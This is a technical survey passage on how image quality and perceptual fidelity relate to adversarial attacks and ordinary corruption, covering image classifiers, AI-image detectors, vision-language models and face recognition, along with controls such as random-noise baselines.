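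The table measures the shift in units of one weight times one 8-bit step.

| Perturbation | PSNR | Shift in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Every number moves 8 steps, random signs | 30.1 dB | Typically 3,104 |
| Every number moves 8 steps, matched signs | 30.1 dB | 1,204,224 |
| 3,104 of the numbers move 1 step, matched signs | 65.0 dB | 3,104 |

The invisible change in the last row has the same effect as random noise that leaves visible grain. To match the second row, random noise would need changes about 12 times the whole range from black to white. Random noise is also very unlikely to come close by chance, since fewer than one draw in a million exceeds five times the typical shift, and a shift of that size is still only 1.3% of what matched signs achieve.

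With unequal weights, the ratio is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which is smaller when a few weights dominate. The ratio is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve around zero. It falls to 39 if only 1% of the weights are nonzero and those are equal in size.

Real networks are not linear, but Szegedy and colleagues found the same difference between random and adversarial noise in their digit experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues also found it when they trained networks on each kind of noise. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of fast gradient sign digits. After training on digits with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$, the error rate was still 86.2%, and with noise spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the rate was 90.4%. Training a larger version on adversarial digits reduced it to 17.9%. They explained, in line with the calculation above, that random noise has an expected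 effect of zero on any weighted sum, so it rarely gives the network a harder example to learn from.

### A control for lost quality

Every attack evaluation therefore needs a control, which is a random perturbation of equal size or equal measured quality, on the same images and the same classifier. If $E$ is the error rate, the control splits the damage into two parts:

$$E_{\text{attack}} - E_{\text{clean}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{random}} - E_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{lost quality}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{attack}} - E_{\text{random}})}_{\text{aim}}$$

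If the evaluator attacks only images that the classifier gets right, $E_{\text{clean}}$ is zero and the random error rate directly measures how much error the loss of quality causes.

For a restricted attack, the easiest control is to randomly flip the signs of the changes in the finished perturbation. This preserves $L_0$, $L_2$, $L_\infty$ and PSNR, except where pixel values hit black or white. It may change SSIM or LPIPS, because adversarial noise often has a pattern that random flips destroy. A second control can adjust the strength of the random noise until its SSIM or LPIPS matches that of the adversarial image.

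Unrestricted attacks have no pixel budget to match, so the only sensible control is one with equal measured image quality. For a recolouring attack, the control could be a random recolouring with the same average colour difference. For an attack that adjusts an image generator's latent code, it could be a random change to the code that gives the same LPIPS distance from the original after decoding.

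The evaluator must draw the random perturbation without consulting the classifier, because a "random" baseline that keeps the best of even 128 tries is a weak attack. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, Yao (2026) studied classifiers that judge from the pixels whether an image is a photograph or the work of an image generator, and in some cases which generator. A search tried random changes and kept whichever one most raised the score for the wrong label. After 128 queries, it had pushed 34% of images past the threshold on one classifier and 16% on another. After 7,200 queries, it had reached 41% and 31%.

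### A larger budget within one attack

Within a single attack, image quality usually falls as the success rate rises. Yao measured both on a classifier built from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Yao used a form of PGD to try to make the classifier label photographs as generated, generated images as photographs, and the output of each of two generators as the other's. Each of these four tasks had 16 images. Fourteen of the 64 images already had the target label before the attack, so Yao counted successes only among the other 50. The quality columns give the range of the four tasks' medians.

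| Budget | Errors caused by the attack | Median SSIM | Median LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 45 of 50 | 0.978–0.985 | 0.005–0.008 |
| 8/255 | 50 of 50 | 0.801–0.853 | 0.077–0.137 |

The 45 successful images at the smaller budget had a median SSIM of 0.978 and a median PSNR of 43.8 dB. Raising the budget fourfold, to 8/255, caused most of the loss in quality but added only five successes. The classifier had already failed on nearly all of the successful images when the noise was barely measurable, though someone who saw only the 8/255 versions might reasonably conclude that it failed because they were noisy.

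Yao retrained the model, which raised its accuracy at naming the origin of unaltered images from 52% to 87%, but the attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time on each of the four tasks with a perturbation size of 2/255.

Yao also tested a different classifier, a ResNet-18 that works directly on pixels, using images altered to fool a CLIP-based imitation of it. At a budget of 8/255, the ResNet-18 mistook 45 of 117 generated images for photographs, but none of 122 photographs for generated images, so noise at this level doesn't confuse it in general. The 45 errors may have occurred because the attack designed for the imitation also worked on the ResNet-18, or because any noise might hide the faint traces that an image generator leaves.

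A random-noise control would show how many of the 45 errors required perturbations designed to fool the classifier. It would measure the share of generated images that pass as photographs when only random noise is added. Yao had already collected most of the data for this control. To train the imitation, Yao obtained the ResNet-18's scores for 4,500 images and for a copy of each with random noise of up to 8/255.

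### Comparisons across many attacks

The link between image quality and attack success can disappear when different attacks are compared. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven restricted attacks on skin, tissue, retina and chest X-ray images at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They attacked four convolutional networks, an older type that builds up an image from local patterns, and three vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image from the start. They tested every attacked image on each network of the same type, for 3,500 combinations.

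The table gives the linear correlation between success rate and each quality measure.

| Networks | Success and SSIM | Success and PSNR | Success and $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers (1,260 combinations) | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional networks (2,240 combinations) | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| All | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

Curl and colleagues conclude that an attack's success is largely independent of both image quality and the size of the perturbation. Fazlija and colleagues similarly found in *SCOOTER* that the number of other classifiers an image fooled was barely related to how modified it looked to people. But the near-zero correlations from the medical images are weak evidence, because the success rate hardly varied with the budget, which left little variation for a quality measure to predict. When the budget rose sixteenfold, the success rate on networks that the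 attack hadn't targeted went from about 75.5% to 79.0% for convolutional networks and stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. It was always at least 99.5% for transformers that the attack had targeted.

It is also unclear whether the attacks caused the high error rates at the smallest budget. All seven networks had been trained on ImageNet and weren't trained further on the medical images. An ImageNet classifier has labels such as "ice bear" and "dishwasher", but none for a skin lesion. If Curl and colleagues gave a network a new, untrained output layer for nine tissue types, it would get about eight out of nine unaltered images wrong. Their success rate is the share of images that a network misclassifies after the perturbation, so it would include these errors. They give no error rates for unaltered images or for random noise.

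The chest X-rays make this explanation more plausible. Transformers misclassified all of them, even when the attack had targeted a different transformer. Each X-ray can also have several correct labels, so it is harder to say what counts as an error.

Ordinary error can't explain all the misclassifications, however, because an image's SSIM and PSNR are the same whichever network classifies it. The same attacked images fooled the convolutional network they targeted 93% to 94% of the time, but other convolutional networks only 75% to 79% of the time. The difference of at least 14 points must come from tailoring the attack to the targeted network. The remaining 75% or so could come from ordinary error, lost quality, or tailoring that also worked on the other networks, and only results for unaltered and randomly perturbed images could separate these causes.

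One of the seven attacks, an ensemble attack, seems to be an exception. It succeeded 92.3% of the time, while the other six succeeded between 80.5% and 81.4% of the time on networks they hadn't targeted. The ensemble attack combines gradients from all the networks of the same type, which appear to include the one being tested. If so, it targeted that network more directly than the "black-box" label suggests.

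### Ordinary blur, noise and compression

Poor image quality can make classifiers err even without an attacker. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four classifiers on blurred, noisy, low-contrast and compressed photographs and found them vulnerable to these distortions, particularly blur and noise.

ImageNet-C, a collection that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), made such tests comparable. It applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet test photographs at five strengths. The usual summary is the mean corruption error, for which *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives the formula

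$$\text{mean corruption error} = \frac{1}{15}\left(\frac{e_1}{a_1} + \frac{e_2}{a_2} + \dots + \frac{e_{15}}{a_{15}}\right)$$

where $e_1$ is the classifier's error rate on the first corruption, averaged over the five strengths, and $a_1$ is the same average for AlexNet, an early classifier. Dividing by AlexNet's errors prevents the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

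AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of unaltered photographs and the later ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9%, which is 45% fewer errors. On corrupted photographs, ResNet-50 scores 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, or only about 23% fewer errors. A second version of the score measures how much error the corruptions add, by first subtracting each classifier's error rate on unaltered photographs. ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet on this version. An earlier paper on the same collection, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), concluded that most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better accuracy in general.

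*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared human observers with three networks on twelve kinds of image degradation, using about 83,000 human trials. People were more accurate than the networks on nearly all of them, and as the images got worse, the networks' mistakes became less like human ones. Training on one type of degradation didn't necessarily help with another. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, or vice versa. A classifier's error rate on noisy images therefore depends partly on how bad the image looks and partly on whether the classifier was trained on that type of noise.

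Recent classifiers handle corrupted images better, but accuracy on clean photographs still doesn't predict how well they do it. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large networks on ImageNet and on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. SigLIP 2 classified 89.1% of unaltered photographs correctly and had a corruption error of 30.0. DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, was slightly less accurate at 88.4% but had a corruption error of 19.6. Its predecessor, DINOv2, had an accuracy of 87.3% and a corruption error of 24.1.

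Smaller models still misclassify about half of images with newer corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small vision transformers on two harder collections at the highest strength, and their average accuracy ranged from 41% to 51%. Accuracy varied widely between corruptions: it was 60% to 67% with one kind of coarse noise, but about 16% when errors had corrupted the image's data. The models also ran in a faster mode that drops part of the image information, so the corruptions may not explain all the errors.

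*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Bao and colleagues that suggests a likely reason why corrupted images are misclassified. As corruption gets stronger, the features that CLIP extracts from different images become more alike, both within a class and between classes. Corruption seems to blur the distinctions the classifier relies on, so images near a decision boundary are misclassified first. An adversarial attack can push a single image across the boundary without blurring those distinctions.

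### Visual severity and the errors of vision-language models

How damaged an image looks can be a poor guide to whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, will make errors. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine of these models in their main comparison, using 42 corruptions at three strengths each and seven changes with no strength levels, such as flipping the image. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require looking at the image, the models answered about 88% correctly without corruption. A strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels to imitate the view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points.

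Earlier ImageNet-C results showed a similar contrast. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightness changes, but 89% as many on glass blur, its smallest improvement among the 15 corruptions. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the networks inside these models read the image as a grid of small patches. Changing the brightness leaves the arrangement inside each patch intact, while glass blur, warping and resizing disturb it. Resizing and warping caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. This explanation doesn't cover ResNet-50, which doesn't divide images into patches, so patches are probably not the only reason.

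The evidence for calling severity a "weak predictor" is incomplete, because the researchers chose what counts as mild or strong separately for each corruption, and viewers didn't rate the results. Mild glass blur also caused larger losses than strong glass blur, so the mild setting may be harsher in some respect than its name implies. With human ratings of the corrupted images, or even their LPIPS scores, researchers could compare a dark image and a shuffled one at equal visual damage.

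Some of the changes can also alter the correct answer, the same label-preservation problem that arises with adversarial attacks. A vertical flip lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.3 points, colour inversion by 10.1 and a horizontal flip by 6.9. But a horizontal flip moves an object on the left to the right, and inversion changes the colour of a red car. Saxena and colleagues kept the original questions and answers, so if some questions ask about position or colour, a model that reads the altered image correctly is marked wrong.

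Saxena and colleagues also include a useful baseline, the accuracy with no image at all. They call the difference between a model's accuracy with and without the image its visual gain. The nine models' average gain was 46.7 points on MMBench, which means they got about 41% right without seeing anything. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions with ten options each, the gain was only 11.9 points, and the models got about 24% right without an image. Dividing a corruption's cost by the visual gain shows how much of the image's benefit it destroys:

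$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy with no image}}$$

The strongest resizing corruption removed 66% of the accuracy gained from seeing the image on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro. A small drop in accuracy can mean either that a model still recognises the image or that it can answer without it. One model on MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B, did slightly better on average with corrupted images than with clean ones. Seeing the images raised its accuracy by only 7.1 points, or about 38 of the 532 questions, so chance may explain much of the difference.

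Studies disagree about JPEG compression. Saxena and colleagues found that the models often handled it well, but *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) reports that compression and motion blur sharply reduced performance. The task may explain some of the disagreement. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli compare models' output with written captions, which can depend on small details, whereas answering a multiple-choice question only requires recognising enough to rule out the other options. Different compression strengths could also produce such a conflict, which is another reason to report measured quality alongside the error rate.

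### Attacks and ordinary damage on the same scale

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (August 2026) come closest to the control described above in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. They plotted detection performance against measured image quality for attacks, JPEG compression, blur and random noise together.

The detectors reconstruct an image by passing it through an image generator's encoder and decoder. An image from that generator usually changes little, while a photograph loses more detail. A detector therefore labels an image as generated if it differs little from its reconstruction. The attacks add noise to a generated image to increase this difference. One attack moves the image's encoding as far as possible from its original value, and the other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the altered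 image and its reconstruction.

Demchenko and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random generated image a more suspicious score than a random photograph. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On images from the generator Midjourney, with a budget of 3/255, both attacks pushed the AUROC below 0.5:

| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS |
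|---|---|---|
| Moves the code | About 0.96 | About 0.24 |
| Increases the reconstruction distance | About 0.96 | About 0.38 |

The attacks generally reduced detection more than ordinary damage did at the same LPIPS. This is direct evidence that targeting the reconstruction error matters, since blur and random noise also lower quality but aren't designed to raise that error. JPEG compression is a less reliable comparison. Its LPIPS was low even when it left obvious artefacts, so equal LPIPS may not mean equal visible damage.

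LPIPS may also exaggerate the damage from the second attack, which has about the same SSIM as the first but a much worse LPIPS. The second attack uses LPIPS in its objective and is designed to change LPIPS features, so it could easily raise the score more than the visible difference justifies. Demchenko and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible without testing them on viewers. A change of three steps out of 255 is a little below the level at which the median participant in Sen and colleagues' panda experiment noticed adversarial noise. Many viewers might therefore miss it, but an LPIPS of 0.24 or 0.38 can't establish that.

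Degrading an image further can weaken an attack. When Demchenko and colleagues compressed the attacked images lightly, at a JPEG quality setting of 90, detection improved slightly. The compression lowered the quality a little more but disturbed the attack's pattern of changes. If lost quality had caused the errors, compression should have added to them. Stronger compression made detection worse again because it also hides the traces that distinguish unaltered generated images from photographs.

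A larger budget didn't always help the attacker either. For one detector, the first attack stopped improving at about 4/255, where the AUROC settled near 0.4 and then rose slightly. Another detector's optional second test barely separated clean Midjourney images from photographs, but it became more reliable as the perturbation grew, apparently because the noise made the images unusual.

### Confident labels for images of nothing

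The most extreme case is an image with no recognisable content. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, produced pictures that people see as static or abstract patterns but that networks identified as particular objects or digits, sometimes with more than 99% confidence. One of their methods imitates evolution. It starts with random pictures, keeps those that the network assigns to some class with the highest confidence, changes them slightly, and repeats this many times.

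These pictures have no source image, so fidelity doesn't apply to them, and they have no correct label for an attack to preserve. They fool a classifier partly because most classifiers can't answer "none of these". A typical ImageNet network turns its raw class scores into confidences that add up to 100%. If one of 1,000 classes has a raw score that is higher than all the others by $g$, and the others are equal, its confidence is

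$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 999\,e^{-g}}$$

A lead of 11.5 gives 99% confidence whatever the picture looks like, so the search can succeed with a pattern that doesn't resemble the training photographs. The matching control is unoptimised static. If the network were just as confident about the static, the search would not have increased its confidence.

An image that people cannot recognise can also contain real evidence of its label. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers could still confidently label CIFAR-10 photographs with 95% of the pixels masked, although people could see nothing meaningful in what remained. The remaining pixels were enough to train new classifiers to high accuracy. In these cases, the network relies on patterns that predict the label in that dataset, though no person would use them.

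High confidence is therefore a poor sign that an image looks like its label, even when the image's content is recognisable. In Yao's tests, generated images that were attacked to score as "photograph", at a budget of 8/255, received an average score of 0.41 for that label, compared with 0.33 for genuine photographs.

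## How image quality affects face recognition and attacks on it

A face recognition system compares two photographs and decides from their similarity whether they show the same person. It can't rely on a fixed list of labels, as an object classifier does, because it has to handle people who weren't in its training data. A poor photograph matters if it changes the similarity enough to change the decision.

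### Similarity scores and match thresholds

The system first finds the face in each photograph. It then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions, a step called alignment. A neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers, the feature vector $f$. The system usually compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{f(a)\cdot f(b)}{\|f(a)\|\,\|f(b)\|}$$

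Identical photographs score 1, and unrelated faces usually score near 0. The system declares a match when the score $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above $\tau$, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it.

In this invented example, an airport gate compares several photographs with Ana's passport picture.

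| Photograph taken at the gate | Similarity | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, sharp | 0.71 | Match | Match |
| Ana, blurred | 0.38 | Match | False non-match |
| Ana's cousin, sharp | 0.33 | False match | No match |
| A stranger, sharp | 0.08 | No match | No match |

The blurred photograph is the same in both columns. The lower threshold accepts it but also lets the cousin through as Ana.

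Operators usually set the threshold by choosing a tolerable false match rate, such as 1%, and finding the score that only 1% of different-person pairs reach. This threshold depends on the network and on how the system prepares its pictures. For the MobileFace network, *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) reports a threshold of 0.288 with aligned crops and 0.402 with whole photographs shrunk to the network's input size. Whole photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, which raises their similarity scores. Ana's blurred picture, at 0.38, would pass the first threshold but fail the second.

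### What "quality" means in biometrics

Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms*, use "quality" to mean utility, which is how useful an image is for recognising the person in it. They distinguish utility from how blurry the image is and how noticeable its compression artefacts are to a viewer. A well-lit profile portrait can have lower utility than an unflattering passport photograph. Utility also differs from fidelity, since an adversarial photograph may look identical to its source and still be useless for matching.

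The international standard for face image quality is ISO/IEC 29794-5, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in April 2025. It covers software that measures how closely a single image follows a standard pose and format, such as the one for passports. ISO's final draft (2024) lists 34 measures, including a unified quality score from a neural network. Others concern how the camera captured the image, such as sharpness, even lighting and compression artefacts, or how the person appeared, such as head pose, open eyes and a neutral expression.

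The draft requires software to implement 23 of these measures for identity documents, 15 for enrolling people in a system, and only seven for a photograph that a gate uses once. Those seven are the unified score, the distance between the eyes, the size of the head and four measures of how the picture is cropped. Sharpness is required only for identity documents, and the check for compression artefacts is always optional. Each organisation decides what scores to accept.

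Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) develops the standard's reference software, Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ). BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* lists border control as one intended use.

### How well quality scores predict failed matches

Researchers test a quality algorithm with an error-versus-discard curve. They take many pairs of photographs, with the same person in both photographs of a pair, and set the face recognition system's match threshold to give a chosen starting false non-match rate, such as 1%. The algorithm scores every photograph, and the lower score in each pair becomes the pair's score. The researchers then discard the lowest-scoring pairs, a few at a time, and recalculate the error rate among the rest.

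Random quality scores would on average leave the error rate unchanged. A perfect algorithm would discard all the failures first, so the error would follow approximately

$$\max(0,\ e_0 - d)$$

where $e_0$ is the starting error and $d$ the share of pairs discarded. With a 1% starting error, discarding 1% of the pairs would be enough to remove every failure.

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* applies this test to border photographs. In one part, NIST compares webcam pictures of arriving passengers with high-quality pictures like those in visa applications. It sets the threshold so that 15 accurate matching algorithms have a false non-match rate of 1%, then recalculates the rate after discarding the worst 1% and 5% of webcam pictures. In another part, NIST discards the worst 20% of a set of kiosk photographs, which has a higher share of very poor images.

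In August 2025, an algorithm from the biometrics company Daon ranked first among 56 in a test that discards the worst 5% of pictures. According to Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, this lowered the false non-match rate from 1% to 0.30%. At those rates, if 1,000 webcam pictures were each used in one comparison, ten would fail to match at first. After the algorithm discarded 50 pictures, about three failures would remain among the other 950. The discarded pictures would include about seven of the ten failures and about 43 pictures that would have matched.

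Poor quality therefore accounts for many failed matches, but even the leading algorithm missed nearly a third of these failures, and most of the pictures it discarded were usable. NIST also found that the algorithms are better at identifying the very least recognisable images than at finding the worst 5%. Progress has been slow. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*, from September 2025, notes that algorithms submitted in 2022 and 2023 were still among the top five in several categories.

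The ranking also depends on the photographs. Schlett and colleagues tested five algorithms on ordinary web photographs and on faces about 30 pixels wide. SER-FIQ came last on the web photographs but almost tied for first on the small faces. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) also points out that a working system rejects images below a fixed quality score rather than a fixed share of images. The number of rejections can therefore rise sharply if the lighting at a gate gets worse.

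### Evading a match and impersonating someone

These curves count failures to recognise the right person, which is the error that some attackers want. In a dodging attack, the altered photograph $x'$ must no longer match other pictures of the same person. In an impersonation attack, it must match a chosen target:

$$\text{Dodging: } s(x', \text{self}) < \tau \qquad\qquad \text{Impersonation: } s(x', \text{target}) \ge \tau$$

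Degrading an image mostly helps dodging, because any loss of identifying detail can make the image less similar to other pictures of the same person. It helps impersonation less, because the image's feature vector has to move towards that of one particular face.

A rough calculation shows how large this difference can be. If degradation turns a 512-number feature vector by 75 degrees in a random direction, its similarity to the original falls to 0.26, which is enough to dodge a threshold of 0.30. A target whose similarity to the original was 0.05 would have a similarity to the degraded vector of about 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Reaching 0.30 by chance would take a rise of nearly seven standard deviations. Real degradation isn't random, and pictures with the same blur or framing may become more alike, as the whole photographs did for MobileFace. That could cause false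 matches, but the attacker couldn't easily choose with whom.

Parlayıcı and colleagues also count a dodging attack as successful when the system detects no face, since it can't match a face it doesn't detect.

Raising the threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reports that a baseline impersonation attack on Amazon's commercial face-comparison service succeeded at most 0.60% of the time at a strict threshold, although it did better at moderate ones. The paper's improved attack reached 63.50% at the strict threshold.

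An incorrect threshold can also distort published results. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 methods for protecting photographs from face recognition and found that ten used the same four thresholds, although they prepared their images differently. The thresholds were meant to give a false match rate of 1%, but with whole photographs they gave between 2.3% and 5.4%, which makes impersonation look easier than it is. They also reran AMT-GAN, a 2022 method that hides its changes in digital makeup. Correcting the thresholds reduced its impersonation success from 30.2% to 14.1% on the same images.

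### The same files with different match outcomes

Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested dodging on 1,000 portraits. They used four older face recognition networks, computing each perturbation on three and testing it on the fourth. MI-FGSM, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The other attack in the table puts more of its allowed perturbation on the face. The researchers tested the same files as whole photographs and again after the alignment and cropping that working systems use.

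| Perturbation | Networks tested | Dodging success, whole photograph | Dodging success, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Four older ones | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| MI-FGSM, recomputed to allow for alignment | Four older ones | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Attack concentrated on the face | Four older ones | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| MI-FGSM | Three newer ones | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Attack concentrated on the face | Three newer ones | 75.5% | 35.1% |

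Both columns in each row use the same image files, so SSIM, LPIPS and visible noise don't change between them. The success rate for the original MI-FGSM images still falls by more than half. Predicting a file's effect on recognition from its visual quality therefore also requires knowing how the system prepares the file.

A finer test by Parlayıcı and colleagues helps separate the effect of the attack's exact pattern from the effect of the image quality lost to its noise. They shifted the points where the program sampled the photograph by half a pixel of the shrunken image, keeping the scale and crop the same. This should leave the noise about as strong, but it disrupts the pattern the attack relies on. The attack's success rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5% against a network called IR152, and from 57.5% to 5.5% against MobileFace. If lost quality had caused most of the failed matches, such a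 small shift would have had little effect.

Against FaceNet, however, success fell only from 47.5% to 36.5%. FaceNet takes larger inputs than the other three networks, so it already sampled the photograph at different points. The remaining successes could come from a part of the pattern that survives the shift, or from the pattern degrading the image as any noise would. Testing random noise of equal strength would help distinguish these explanations.

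The recomputed MI-FGSM images offer the closest comparison here of attack strength at equal fidelity. They had the same pixel budget as the original attack images but raised dodging success on aligned crops from 24.4% to 74.6%. Based on four image-quality measures, Parlayıcı and colleagues say that extra distortion does not explain the increase.

These tests compared each altered portrait with the unaltered version of the same photograph, whereas a working system would normally store a different photograph of the person. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other photographs of 142 people, aligning the images still lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 27.5 percentage points. The success rate was also lower on Face++, a commercial service, where MI-FGSM images avoided a match 13.1% of the time, compared with 72.0% in the whole-photograph test.

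### Visual quality across different face attacks

Most other studies compare attacks that differ in both appearance and strength, so they can't isolate the effect of visual fidelity. Quality scores can also rank attacks differently, as in the ImageNet comparisons. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which measures impersonation success at a false match rate of 1%, reports an SSIM of 0.981 and a PSNR of 28.18 dB for its own images. TIP-IM, an older attack, has a lower SSIM (0.924) but a much better PSNR (33.21 dB). Adv-Diffusion has the lowest SSIM and PSNR of the three but a better FID than TIP-IM (22.58 against 38.73). *Adv-TGD* argues that structure matters more for a convincing face, which favours its own images.

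An attack on face recognition can succeed even when it visibly damages the image. *DiffAttack* (2026), a face study that shares its name with the ImageNet attack, reports that rival methods fool the matching system despite leaving ghosting and unnatural skin that people would notice. But conspicuous changes don't always work. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), painters applied computed patterns to the faces of 20 participants. The paint moved typical similarity scores well towards the threshold, but some participants still matched their own photographs.

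Making an attack look natural can weaken it. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tested patches on a system that searches a collection for other pictures of the same person. The study measured mean average precision, which is high when the correct pictures appear near the top of the results. When the attacker knew the network, an unrestricted patch reduced it from 90% to 0.4%, and a natural-looking patch reduced it to 5%. The natural-looking patch was much less effective on unfamiliar networks, which the study attributes to the limits on its design.

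People who alter their own photographs for privacy may not want an invisible change. In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) made protective filters that imitate popular Instagram effects. They compared these with Fawkes and LowKey, two earlier tools designed to change photographs as little as possible. The filters were at least as effective against open-source face recognition models, and the 630 people in the user study found them significantly more acceptable. The filters would get lower fidelity scores for a visible change that users preferred. The study did not test whether people would take the pictures for unedited ones.

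A picture can also lose information that viewers never see. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, processed one face with six methods for hiding identity and checked whether software could still measure the person's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour. The measurement worked better with a visibly noisy method (0.80 out of 1) than with an invisible PGD perturbation (0.57). This is only one face, but it shows that a better-looking image can be less useful to software for tasks other than recognising identity, too.

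### Whether quality checks reject adversarial faces

A quality check at capture should stop some crude dodging. A person gains little from a blurred or badly posed photograph if the camera rejects it and takes another. Glasses or coverings that hide the eyes could also fail a check, since the ISO draft requires a measure of eye visibility for identity documents and enrolment. That measure is optional for single-use gate photographs, and none of the draft's 34 measures is specifically for makeup.

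Small digital perturbations are harder to catch with quality checks because they don't change the pose, the crop or the distance between the eyes, which are among the main things the checks measure. Noise might change the sharpness score or the unified score, but wouldn't necessarily lower either one. The unified score comes from a network trained on MS1MV2, a face dataset that researchers also use to train matching networks, so an attack on a matcher might affect this score too. A check at the camera also can't detect later changes to the file.

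*FaceQAN* (2022) scores the quality of a face photograph by how a matching network responds to adversarial noise. This score predicted recognition performance about as well as other leading methods. But FaceQAN uses the noise to judge ordinary photographs, and its results don't show whether it would reject a photograph that had already been attacked.

Yang (2025), *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, describes separate NIST evaluations for detecting defects in a photograph and for detecting deliberate deception. The second covers presentation attacks, such as showing the camera a mask or another person's photograph. Identity Week's *Two NIST studies evaluate face recognition software* reports that none of 82 algorithms detected all nine types of attack that NIST tried. Combining four of the algorithms that did best on the impersonation test worked better than using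 any one alone, according to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*. These results concern physical deception, so they don't establish how well the same software would detect altered pixels.

A direct test would be to run OFIQ on source photographs and their adversarial versions, then compare how many of each are rejected at the same quality cutoff.

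## Whether adversarial changes alter what people recognise

Researchers usually assume in attack papers that a small perturbation doesn't change what people recognise. Several groups have tested this by asking people to name the objects in adversarial images, choose between the images or guess the label a classifier gave each one. These tasks measure different things, and a small shift in people's choices doesn't mean that they mistook one object for another.

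### Photographs shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether an attack on neural networks transfers to people. Nobody can compute a gradient for a brain, so they attacked ten networks at once. An image that fools many networks is more likely to fool an unfamiliar one. They also added a layer at the front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture, much as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on details that people can't see.

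In each trial, one of 38 participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to classify it. The choice was between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a weak influence can show up in their error rate.

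Elsayed and colleagues wanted the perturbation to be visible but too weak to change what someone with unlimited time would call the picture. It changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255, about eight times the level at which the median viewer noticed noise in Sen and colleagues' panda experiment.

People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on clean ones, but any visible noise might have that effect. The control therefore used the same perturbation $\delta$ turned upside down:

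$$x_{\text{attack}} = x + \delta \qquad\qquad x_{\text{control}} = x + \mathrm{flip}(\delta)$$

The control image uses the flipped perturbation, so it has the same $L_2$, $L_\infty$ and PSNR as the adversarial image, but the changes no longer line up with the picture. Flipping the perturbation removed nearly all of its effect on classifiers. On two networks outside the original ten, the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped perturbation changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

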